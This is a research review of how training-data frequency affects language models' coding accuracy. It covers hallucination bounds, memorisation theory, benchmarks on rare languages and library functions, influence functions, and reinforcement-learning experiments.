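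If a function accounts for a share p of all calls, the chance that it is absent from n sampled calls is (1 − p)^n. The expected total share of the absent functions, which statisticians call the missing mass, is therefore Σ p(1 − p)^n. The expected number of functions that occur exactly once, divided by n, is Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). The terms for rare functions are almost equal in the two sums, and common functions add almost nothing to either.

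In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) apply this to false statements by language models. They consider "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone had for lunch. They assume the model is calibrated, which roughly means that statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often in real text. A calibrated model must give unseen statements a total probability close to the missing mass. It can't tell which of these statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements. The rate of false statements should therefore be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

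Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". Their bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by N, the number of training examples. E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms total about one percentage point, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, a calibrated model should get at least 19% wrong.

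Some facts about code are arbitrary, like birthdays. Nobody can derive the name of an obscure configuration option, and many wrong names are plausible. A model may well get the unit of the `corpnet` timeout wrong too, but the bound gives no minimum rate for that error. If the only plausible wrong units are seconds and microseconds, E is 2, the term 2/E is 1, and the right-hand side cannot be above zero.

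The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also fits code badly, because programmers name things by convention. Someone who knows that a library has `read_csv` and `read_json` can reasonably guess `read_excel`. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and treats some unseen statements as more plausible than others. A model that gives probability to unseen statements can then produce new truths as well as errors. In experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more correct discoveries. The same tendency to go beyond the training data may lead a coding assistant to guess real functions it has never seen and also to invent ones that don't exist.

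Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model which puts probability on statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce some false ones, and that enlarging the training set cannot by itself prevent this. Their proof also assumes that unseen facts are equally likely, but it does not require the model to be calibrated. More data can still reduce how often the model produces statements outside its training data.

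In the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the errors in some cases but worsened calibration. A developer can therefore reduce false statements by accepting less accurate probabilities. This is consistent with the theory, in which the minimum error rate falls as miscalibration (δ) grows.

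Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear more than once, or on facts that follow from rules. Kalai and colleagues add that false statements are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training, since one could build a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know". They think confident errors persist partly because of how models are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, a coding agent that stops to ask which unit `corpnet` uses scores zero, while one that guesses might pass.

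### Why good learners memorise rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why a model should not ignore patterns it has met only once. Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small groups whose sizes follow a long-tailed distribution. Some groups will have only one example in the training set. That example may come from a group too rare to affect test results, or from a somewhat larger one that will probably appear in testing. One example is not enough to tell which, so to do well on the larger groups, a model has to memorise the useless examples too.

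Feldman gives a numerical example in which 50,000 groups have sizes proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the learner gets 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner.

Each rare pattern adds almost nothing to the average loss, but together they add a lot, so training still pushes a large model to store many of them. The same theory implies that compressing a model reduces accuracy most on the rarer groups. A small code model may therefore match a large one on everyday Python but do much worse on obscure libraries.

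Feldman's proof concerns classifiers, which put examples into categories. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such results carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can use memorised rare examples flexibly, as parts of new combinations. For example, a model that remembers one unusual authentication call may use it in a program unlike the one where it appeared.

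### Errors over many steps

Longer tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If an agent needs 50 steps and gets each one right with probability 0.99, it completes the task with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. At 0.95 per step, the probability is 0.95^50, or about 0.08. An unfamiliar codebase that lowers the per-step probability by four percentage points could therefore turn a task the agent usually completes into one it nearly always fails.

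The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one. But coding agents run tests, which help them find and fix errors. If the agent fixes half of the errors in the second case this way, the chance of success rises from 8% to about 28%, and if it fixes 90%, the chance rises to about 78%. Tests help less with rare patterns if they contain the same mistake as the model's code.

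Errors are often correlated. An agent that assumes `corpnet` timeouts are in seconds will probably get all ten calls wrong, and one that reads the source will probably get all ten right. Success then depends on a single early decision, and multiplying ten separate probabilities underestimates the chance of getting every call right.

Even the assumption of a constant error rate can be badly wrong. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in ever longer lists. Accuracy stayed close to 100% and then collapsed, at a length of 50 items for the median model and 627 for the best. The collapse typically took place over a range of lengths about a tenth as wide as the length at which it occurred. With a constant chance of error per item, accuracy would have declined gradually, and the list on which a model scored 20% would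 have been about seven times as long as the one on which it scored 80%.

Dai and Fan do not claim that counting predicts success on long software tasks. Some of the models they tested got several times further on tasks that let them write down the running value, and an agent can likewise keep notes in a file. But their result is a reason not to estimate performance on a long task by multiplying the success rates of short ones.

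### Why the theory cannot pick out the task that will fail

The theory predicts that, other things being equal, a model should tend to do worse on rarer patterns, worse still when a rare pattern resembles a common one, and worst when the task has many steps that nobody checks. Predicting whether a particular request will fail would also require knowing the real frequencies in the training data, how strongly the model weights each cue, and how much it can look up. Counts from public repositories give rough estimates of the frequencies, but the other two are much harder to measure from outside the model.

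Even complete access to the training data may not be enough to predict when a model will fail. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied open models whose developers had published their data and many intermediate versions. In one test, the prompt contained three solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model could continue the sequence with 4 or do the subtraction. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

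Wen and colleagues suggest that general procedures and shallow shortcuts compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which one the model uses. They also found that a version of the model that relied on a shortcut for one dataset often did not for a similar one. If this is right, two models with almost the same training could fail on different rare tasks, and nobody could predict which tasks from their frequency in the training data alone.

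Developers and users can also make correct code more likely by putting documentation in the prompt, which can be a very strong cue. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on altered images that contradicted what the models had learned about the world. On counting questions, many correct answers started with a probability near zero and became far more likely after 16 examples in the prompt. A few correct `corpnet` calls might help a coding assistant in the same way, though the effect may not be as large for code.

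Post-training also changes how often a model uses skills it already has. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made a small base model begin its answers with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, about the level of a version trained by reinforcement learning, and its score on the 164 Python problems used to test Codex also improved. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Much of what looked like a new skill was already in the base model, but the model seldom began its answers in a way that led to it.

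Some failures on rare patterns may happen because the model has learned the right approach but gives it too little probability. Post-training, a better prompt or a few more attempts could fix these failures.

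## Counting training examples and comparing them with success

A simple way to test the theory is to count how often patterns appear in training data and check whether models handle the common ones better than the rare ones. Most researchers use public code for the count, and they usually find that models do better with more common programming languages and functions, as the theory predicts. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from training frequency, because rare languages and libraries also differ from popular ones in other ways.

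### Comparing programming languages

An early large comparison, *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises* (Barbero Jiménez, 2024), tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 14,346 exercises in eight programming languages. The exercises came from Codewars, a website where programmers solve graded problems. The model did best in Python and JavaScript, less well in Julia, and very poorly in the old business language COBOL, where many of its programs had syntax errors. It scored higher in languages with more activity on GitHub. The comparison is rough because the exercises differed between languages.

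GPT-4o-mini also did better on older exercises. Solutions to these have had longer to spread, and a GitHub search for "codewars" found about 38,500 public repositories containing solutions. But human users did better on older exercises too. The users may have copied published answers, or the newer exercises may be harder for their grade.

Barbero Jiménez then tried to estimate how much each factor mattered by training a much simpler model to predict whether GPT-4o-mini would solve an exercise. Signs of difficulty, such as the exercise's grade and the share of users who finished it, accounted for 46.6% of the influence on the simple model's predictions. Another 37.4% came from signs that the answer had leaked into the training data, such as the exercise's age and the number of users who had finished it. The remaining 16% came from the programming language.

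The paper's conclusion that leakage seems to account for up to 37.4% of GPT-4o-mini's performance is too strong, because the percentages describe the simple model, whose predictions were wrong a quarter of the time. The groups also overlap, as Barbero Jiménez acknowledges. Easy exercises have more finishers, so the number of finishers partly measures difficulty, and the number who finished in a particular language partly measures that language's popularity. For the same reasons, the 16% is not a good estimate of how much a language's rarity matters.

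A fairer comparison gives models the same problems in every language. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) tested 24 open models on recent competition problems in twelve languages. Every program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, so the same hidden tests work for all twelve. On problems from February to May 2025, the models averaged about 48% in Python, 44% in Java and C++, and less than 29% in Scala.

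The gaps varied a lot from model to model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust. The largest Qwen3 reasoning model scored 74.0% in Python but only 47.7% in Rust. Both developers could draw on the same public Rust code, so the difference probably comes from what they chose to train on and how. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, which had no explicit training in multiple languages, scored 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust, a gap that a count of public Rust code would hardly have helped predict.

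More attempts nearly closed the gap for some models. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 54.1% in Scala on pass@1, but on pass@10 it reached 84.0%, against 87.0% in Python. It could evidently write most of the Scala programs, but less reliably than the Python ones. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B reached only 18.3% in Rust even with ten attempts, so it probably lacked much of the knowledge it needed.

Part of the Scala gap may come from the test setup, since a model will fail if an old compiler rejects its correct modern code. The paper's appendix lists a Scala compiler from 2016. For C#, it lists Mono, an older alternative to Microsoft's current tools, although the main text names a newer toolchain. Scala and C# were GPT-OSS-120B's two weakest languages. C# is very popular, so rarity is unlikely to explain its low score.

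Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, studied Cangjie, a language much rarer than Scala that was released in 2024 for writing apps on Huawei's HarmonyOS. Their benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 Python tasks that they translated into Cangjie by hand, including the 164 problems that OpenAI used to test Codex. GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the tasks unaided, and Kimi-K2, the best of the other five models, solved 15.3%.

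Most of these attempts failed to compile, including about 95% of GPT-5's programs. About 84% of the failures across the six models came from using another language's syntax, such as writing `if x > 0:` without the parentheses that Cangjie requires. Adding a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's syntax to the prompt raised GPT-5's score to 50.4%. It reached 66.9% as an agent that could read the documentation and run the compiler. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from missing knowledge that a few pages could supply.

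The summary helped less with larger programs. GPT-5 solved 96.3% of the 164 short problems at least once in ten attempts, but only 42.9% of the tasks that required a whole class (a bundle of related functions and data). Once models got the syntax right, they more often called library functions that Cangjie lacks or mixed incompatible types.

These results give little evidence of whether GPT-5 could work out a new algorithm in Cangjie. The 164 problems are among the best known in the field, and GPT-5 has probably seen Python solutions to all of them. Cangjie's concepts are also conventional, unlike those of the esoteric languages used in some harder tests, so a model can apply most of what it has learned about programming.

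However, carrying over too much can do harm. When Cheng and colleagues added a correct Python solution to the prompt alongside the syntax summary, GPT-5's score on the 164 problems fell from 64.0% to 44.5%, mainly because fewer programs compiled. A common pattern seems to have displaced a similar rare one. But the agent could read the compiler's error messages and revise its code, and adding the Python solution raised its score on all 248 tasks from 66.9% to 77.0%.

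### Comparing library functions

Programming languages differ in much more than frequency, so it helps to compare functions within one language. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) does this with CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 short Python tasks that use the official libraries for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each task stops just before a call to a library function, and the model has to write the call.

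Jain and colleagues estimated how familiar each function was by counting how often its name appeared in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public code collection. They called a function low-frequency if its name appeared at most 10 times, medium-frequency for 11 to 100 times, and high-frequency for more than 100. Within each group, they chose functions with varying numbers of required arguments, so that the rare functions would not be harder just because their calls were longer.

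A call counted as valid if it named a suitable function and passed arguments that the function accepts. The check ignored the values of those arguments, so it would have accepted `timeout=5` in the `corpnet` example. The true rate of correct calls may be lower than the reported rate.

GPT-4o made valid calls to 93.7% of the high-frequency functions, 78.7% of the medium-frequency ones and 38.6% of the low-frequency ones, although it was good at programming in general and scored 90.2% on the 164 Codex problems. StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, so the counts are much closer to its real training frequencies and its results are especially informative. The 15-billion-parameter version scored 88.8%, 57.3% and 24.7% on the same three groups of functions.

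Using a larger model helped most with rare functions. Between the 1.3-billion- and 33-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeekCoder, the share of valid calls rose from 79% to 90% for high-frequency functions and from 5% to 35% for low-frequency ones. This fits Feldman's theory, in which a smaller model loses accuracy mainly on rare cases.

Jain and colleagues also sorted the invalid calls to low-frequency functions by type, for the largest model in each of five families. Depending on the model, 53% to 59% of these calls were to functions that do not exist. For GPT-4o, 53% were to nonexistent functions, 34% used the right function with the wrong arguments, and 13% used a real function that did something else.

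The invented names were often plausible. One task asked for the latest upgrade details of a deployment, and Google's CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The model had learned how such libraries usually name functions, but not the name of this one. Nobody could reliably deduce that name, so it is close to the arbitrary facts in Kalai and Vempala's theory.

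If the problem is a missing fact, documentation should help. Jain and colleagues tested this on the smallest StarCoder2 model by always supplying documentation for the right function. The model's share of valid calls across all the functions rose from 41.8% to 52.7% when they supplied only the function's name, and to 86.8% when they also listed its arguments. The full documentation was about thirteen times as long and added only two percentage points.

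In practice, an assistant has to find the right documentation first. Jain and colleagues simulated a search tool that found the right page only half the time, and gave the model one page per task. They also tried looking up documentation only when the function named in the model's first attempt didn't exist or the model had given that name a low probability. These are the shares of GPT-4o's calls that were valid:

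| Appearances in The Stack v2 | No documentation | Documentation every time | Documentation only when in doubt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–10 | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| 11–100 | 78.7% | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| More than 100 | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |

Documentation helped with the rare functions even though half of it was wrong, but it badly hurt performance on functions that GPT-4o already knew. For the smallest StarCoder2 model, documentation stopped hurting performance on high-frequency functions only when the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. Searching selectively avoided most of this harm, because GPT-4o triggered a search on only 3% of the high-frequency tasks, compared with 51% of the low-frequency ones.

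GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers do not seem to have repeated this comparison on the leading models of 2026. But evidence from 2025 suggests that the gap between popular and niche tools persisted. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming problems in nine languages. The models succeeded substantially more often in mainstream languages and had high rates of compiler errors in niche ones. Coding assistants running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap between popular and niche frameworks.

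The five models in the language tests included small, cheap ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may be smaller for the strongest models. Documentation also helped with less common Python libraries. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025), which covers 1,017 functions and other interfaces from four such libraries, retrieving documentation increased correct use by 83% to 220%.

### Other explanations for the gap

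Models may do worse in rare languages partly because those languages are stricter and so harder to write, but strictness cannot explain everything. Rust, for instance, has strict rules about which part of a program owns each piece of data, and its compiler rejects code that breaks them. Ivanova and colleagues found more compiler and type errors in compiled languages than in Python, which checks much less before a program runs. But models did nearly as well in Java and C++ as in Python. And in the Cangjie experiment, a short syntax summary raised GPT-5's score tenfold, even though the language was just as strict as before.

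Poor documentation and tools probably explain another part of the gap. A young language such as Cangjie has few examples and unfinished documentation, so people would struggle with it too. These problems matter less in CloudAPIBench, where all the tasks are in Python and all the functions come from official libraries with published documentation. The steep drop in success from common to rare functions in that test is therefore better evidence for an effect of frequency than any comparison of languages is.

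Even there, the rare functions may have names that are harder to guess. Someone who knew what the functions did could easily guess the name `add_user_to_group`, a high-frequency function, but probably not `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The low-frequency group also includes recently released functions, so GPT-4o's 38.6% may combine results for functions that appeared a few times in its training data with results for functions that never appeared there.

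Outdated knowledge is also easy to mistake for rarity. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 generated programs that used fast-changing frameworks such as LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. They found import errors (mistakes in the lines that load a library) in 84 of the programs. The most common mistake was importing a real component from the wrong place, and only 25 programs imported something that did not exist.

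For example, after LangChain's developers moved a component called `PyPDFLoader`, GPT-5.2 still imported it from its old location. Public code may well contain more examples of the old location than the new one. If so, LangChain would look familiar by any count of repositories, but the model would be wrong because it had learned the most common pattern.

Popularity is also an imperfect measure of how much a model has learned. Gu and colleagues counted more than three times as many GitHub repositories with over 100 stars for Java as for Rust, but GPT-OSS-120B scored about 70% in both languages. Additional examples probably help less and less once a model has seen enough. GPT-4o made valid calls to most of the functions that appeared only 11 to 100 times, so the most serious problems may be limited to very rare patterns.

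Some errors aren't even roughly related to popularity. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages that five recent models mentioned did not exist. All five invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, although Python is at least as well represented in public code. Results outside programming are mixed too. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that models invent authors more often for little-cited papers. But *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relationship between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it.

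### Tracing answers back to training documents

Counting training examples can show that a model does better on patterns with more examples, but not whether it stores many separate answers or learns one procedure that covers them all. Researchers can investigate this by estimating which training documents affected a particular answer.

Suppose a model writes `timeout=5`, and a researcher wants to know how much one document contributed. The direct method would be to remove the document, train the model again from scratch and see how much less likely the answer became. Doing this for millions of documents would be hopelessly expensive. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead, in four steps:

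1. Calculate which small changes to the model's parameters would make the answer more likely.
2. Calculate which small changes the training algorithm would make if it gave the document slightly more weight.
3. Adjust those changes for the rest of the training data, which resists some changes more than others.
4. Compare the results of steps 1 and 3. The document gets a positive score if it pushes the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely, a negative score if it pushes them the opposite way, and a score near zero if the two have little to do with each other.

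In symbols, the score is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

where f is the log-probability of the answer and L is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in parameter space in which each of these rises fastest. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and dividing by it makes the adjustment in step 3. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

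In the timeout example, code that uses the Requests library would probably score well above zero. Documentation for `corpnet` might score below zero, because it would make `timeout=5000` more likely instead. A cake recipe should score about zero.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining data for even one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so the paper used a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

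Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. For each model, Ruis and colleagues chose types of reasoning question that it already answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 documents with the highest scores for each question. For the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they did find results of individual steps elsewhere in the sample, but not in the most influential documents.

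Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. To check whether similar wording alone explained the overlap, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning. The overlap mostly disappeared for these control questions.

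Code influenced the answers even though the questions were about mathematics. For the larger model, documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or in equations, were among the 100 most influential for all 20 slope questions. One was a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line from two points. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes many programming questions, appeared among the top documents about ten times as often as its share of the training data would predict. Other code sources appeared about twice as often as their share would predict. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so adding more of it would not necessarily help.

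These results are good evidence that the models had learned general procedures and were not recalling stored answers, but they do not show new inference, since applying a published formula to new numbers is itself a familiar pattern. The results also support the view that success depends on training coverage, because the most influential documents often demonstrated the procedure the question required. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models could have succeeded without such examples.

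If code works the same way, a model should be able to use a familiar algorithm in a rare language once it knows the syntax, as GPT-5 did in Cangjie. Recalling the names of obscure functions is more like answering the factual questions, because a model must either have seen each name or look it up.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents that mattered most for reasoning may have been so rare that their sample missed them. If so, the models could have depended on a few specific documents after all. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the top documents they found were clearly relevant and influenced similar questions in similar ways. It would also be odd for a model to need very rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. But they studied only two models on simple mathematics, and their calculations left out post-training and part of the network.

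In a retraining check of the method, removing the most influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Repeating that check on a large model's pretraining data would cost too much, so the most direct evidence about pretraining comes from smaller experiments that change the training mixture.

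## Experiments that change what the model is trained on

To test whether training data explains why models do badly in rare programming languages, researchers train the same model on different mixtures of code. Most other possible causes, such as Rust's strictness or Julia's thin documentation, stay the same across mixtures, so if the scores change, the mixture is almost certainly the cause.

### Giving rare languages a larger share

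In *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution*, Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023) varied the proportions of 14 programming languages in the training data. They counted seven as high-resource, including Java and Python, and seven as low-resource: Dart, Lua, Rust, C#, R, Julia and Haskell. For each of three model sizes, they trained five versions. They trained one on the languages in the proportions found in public code. For the other four, they gave the low-resource languages a larger share and limited each file to at most one, two, three or four repeats, with a different limit for each version. All five versions received the same total amount of training, so more training on low-resource languages meant less on high-resource ones.

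The researchers then used their testing software, BabelCode, to convert 161 of the 164 Codex problems into all 14 languages. The table shows how rebalancing changed the share of problems that the models solved within 100 attempts, relative to the natural mixture:

| Model size (parameters) | Low-resource languages | High-resource languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | +112% | −15% |
| 2 billion | +68% | −14% |
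| 4 billion | +19% | −9% |

The large percentages partly reflect low starting points. In the low-resource languages, programs from the models trained on the natural mixture passed an average of 5.1% of the tests for each problem. The average rose to 9.5% when each file could appear once and 10.5% when it could appear twice, so fresh examples seem to help much more than repeated ones.

The larger models also trained for longer, so it is hard to say why they benefited less. The largest trained on 100 billion tokens and the smallest on about 20 billion, so even with the natural mixture the largest trained on roughly five times as much Haskell. Rebalancing also may not always lower scores in common languages. When the task was to translate Python functions into other languages, it improved the largest model's average score even in high-resource languages.

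### Teaching a model an unfamiliar library

A company with a private library can rarely afford to train a model from scratch, but it can fine-tune one by continuing a finished model's training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tried this with two Python libraries from 2024 that were new enough to stand in for private ones. The ndonnx library works with arrays and machine-learning models, and numba-cuda runs Python code on graphics processors. To check that the libraries were unfamiliar, the researchers gave three small models the name of each function and asked for its exact arguments. The best model was right 0.2% of the time for ndonnx and 7% for numba-cuda.

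Zhang and colleagues put documentation for exactly the functions each task needed into the prompt, but even DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, improved only from 30% to 39% on the numba-cuda tasks. Jain and colleagues had found much larger gains on their cloud libraries, probably because each of their tasks needed a single call, while the numba-cuda tasks needed almost seven different functions on average. In one failure, a small model gave `ndonnx.where` one argument, although the description in its prompt listed three.

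The researchers therefore built PriCoder, a system that makes practice examples from a library's documentation in three steps:

1. The model reads the documentation for one to five functions, chosen to favour those with few examples so far, and writes a small task with a solution.
2. It combines two or three finished examples into a more complex task.
3. The system discards examples that are not valid Python or that fail tests the model has written for them. A language model then rejects unrealistic tasks and solutions that don't fit their task.

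Each model wrote its own examples, so the gains did not come from copying a stronger model. Running the code did most of the filtering, and between 15% and 44% of the syntactically valid examples survived it. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples for ndonnx or 6,000 for numba-cuda, and tested it without any documentation. These are the pass@1 scores of two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, under different conditions:

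| Condition | Qwen, ndonnx | Qwen, numba-cuda | Llama, ndonnx | Llama, numba-cuda |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No help | 23.4% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| Right documentation in the prompt | 52.6% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 13.1% |
| Fine-tuned on PriCoder examples | 48.0% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuned on examples for the other library | 23.6% | 12.6% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the library's source code | 19.8% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 1.3% |

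Examples for the other library had much the same format but did not help, so the models must have learned something about the library itself. More examples also helped. A third model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, solved 33% of the ndonnx tasks within five attempts before fine-tuning, 51% after 1,000 examples, 61.5% after 10,000 and 68.5% after 40,000. This is very direct evidence for an effect of coverage, since only the number of examples changed.

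Fine-tuning on the library's source code made both models worse. Each training example gave a function's name, arguments and description, and the models learned to write the code inside the function. This trained them to implement functions such as `ndonnx.where`, while the test required them to write programs that call those functions. Zhang and colleagues did not test the cause of the failure, but this mismatch is the most likely cause. The damage may also have extended beyond the library. The share of Qwen's numba-cuda programs that ran without crashing fell from 27% to 5%, perhaps because the model had begun to answer ordinary requests with code that belongs inside a library.

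Other ways of training on source code might work better, such as mixing it with examples of use. But the result suggests that `corpnet` calls could still be unfamiliar to a model trained on all of `corpnet`'s source code. Putting source code in the prompt didn't reliably help either. Adding the source of the required functions to the documentation barely changed Qwen's score on ndonnx and lowered it from 25% to 5% on numba-cuda. A leading model would probably handle the extra text better.

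### The dispute over reinforcement learning

PriCoder gives a model worked examples to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only tasks and a score, so the model can learn only from solutions it produces in its own attempts. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether a model can learn anything really new this way.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly does not add reasoning abilities. They reasoned that if it did, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve even in many attempts. When they compared models before and after training, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the originals caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter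 original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

The pattern was the same for code, where a lucky guess almost never passes every test. In one training run on mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but cause it to lose some of the less likely ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions did let it solve problems it could not solve before. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training, or training in which the model acts over many steps, would do more.

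The arithmetic of a popular algorithm, GRPO, helps explain the result. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. If one attempt in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the task.

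This matters most for rare patterns. If a model solves a task one time in ten, 81% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one success, compared with only 1.6% if it solves the task one time in a thousand. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem is especially severe when a model has had no exposure to a domain or style of reasoning. Reinforcement learning could therefore widen the gap that pretraining left, because it gives the most practice on tasks the model can already sometimes do.

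### Invented puzzles

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way round this for some tasks. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Factories have two kinds of working part: one removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a small programming language for describing factories and generated new puzzles for it. The prompt explains all the rules, so missing information does not explain a model's failure.

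In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions failed, as the formula predicts. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, but its progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.

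Sun and colleagues succeeded by giving partial credit at first and then rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of its training puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole test set. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". A 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer showed the same jump.

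Defenders of Yue's view could reply that 128 failures per puzzle do not prove that the original model could never solve one. If it had one chance in 100,000 per attempt, it would probably have failed all 12,800 test attempts. But the 450 flat steps involved about 350,000 attempts, enough for a few successes that the algorithm could reinforce. The experiment cannot rule this out. At such odds, though, a user could not tell the original model from one that lacked the ability.

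It is less clear whether this counts as new inference. The training data had no solutions in this language, and the model found them by trial and error. But the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have adapted something it already knew. It also found the solutions during training, with an automatic checker and a very large number of attempts, so the finished model would be applying a familiar pattern when a user gave it such a puzzle.

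On a harder family of puzzles, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on other puzzles. Practice at matching patterns of colours led to near-complete success on the original family, but practice at reading the tape as a binary number did not, although the two kinds of puzzle were about equally difficult. This suggests that a model learns a rare pattern more easily if it has already learned one with a similar structure.

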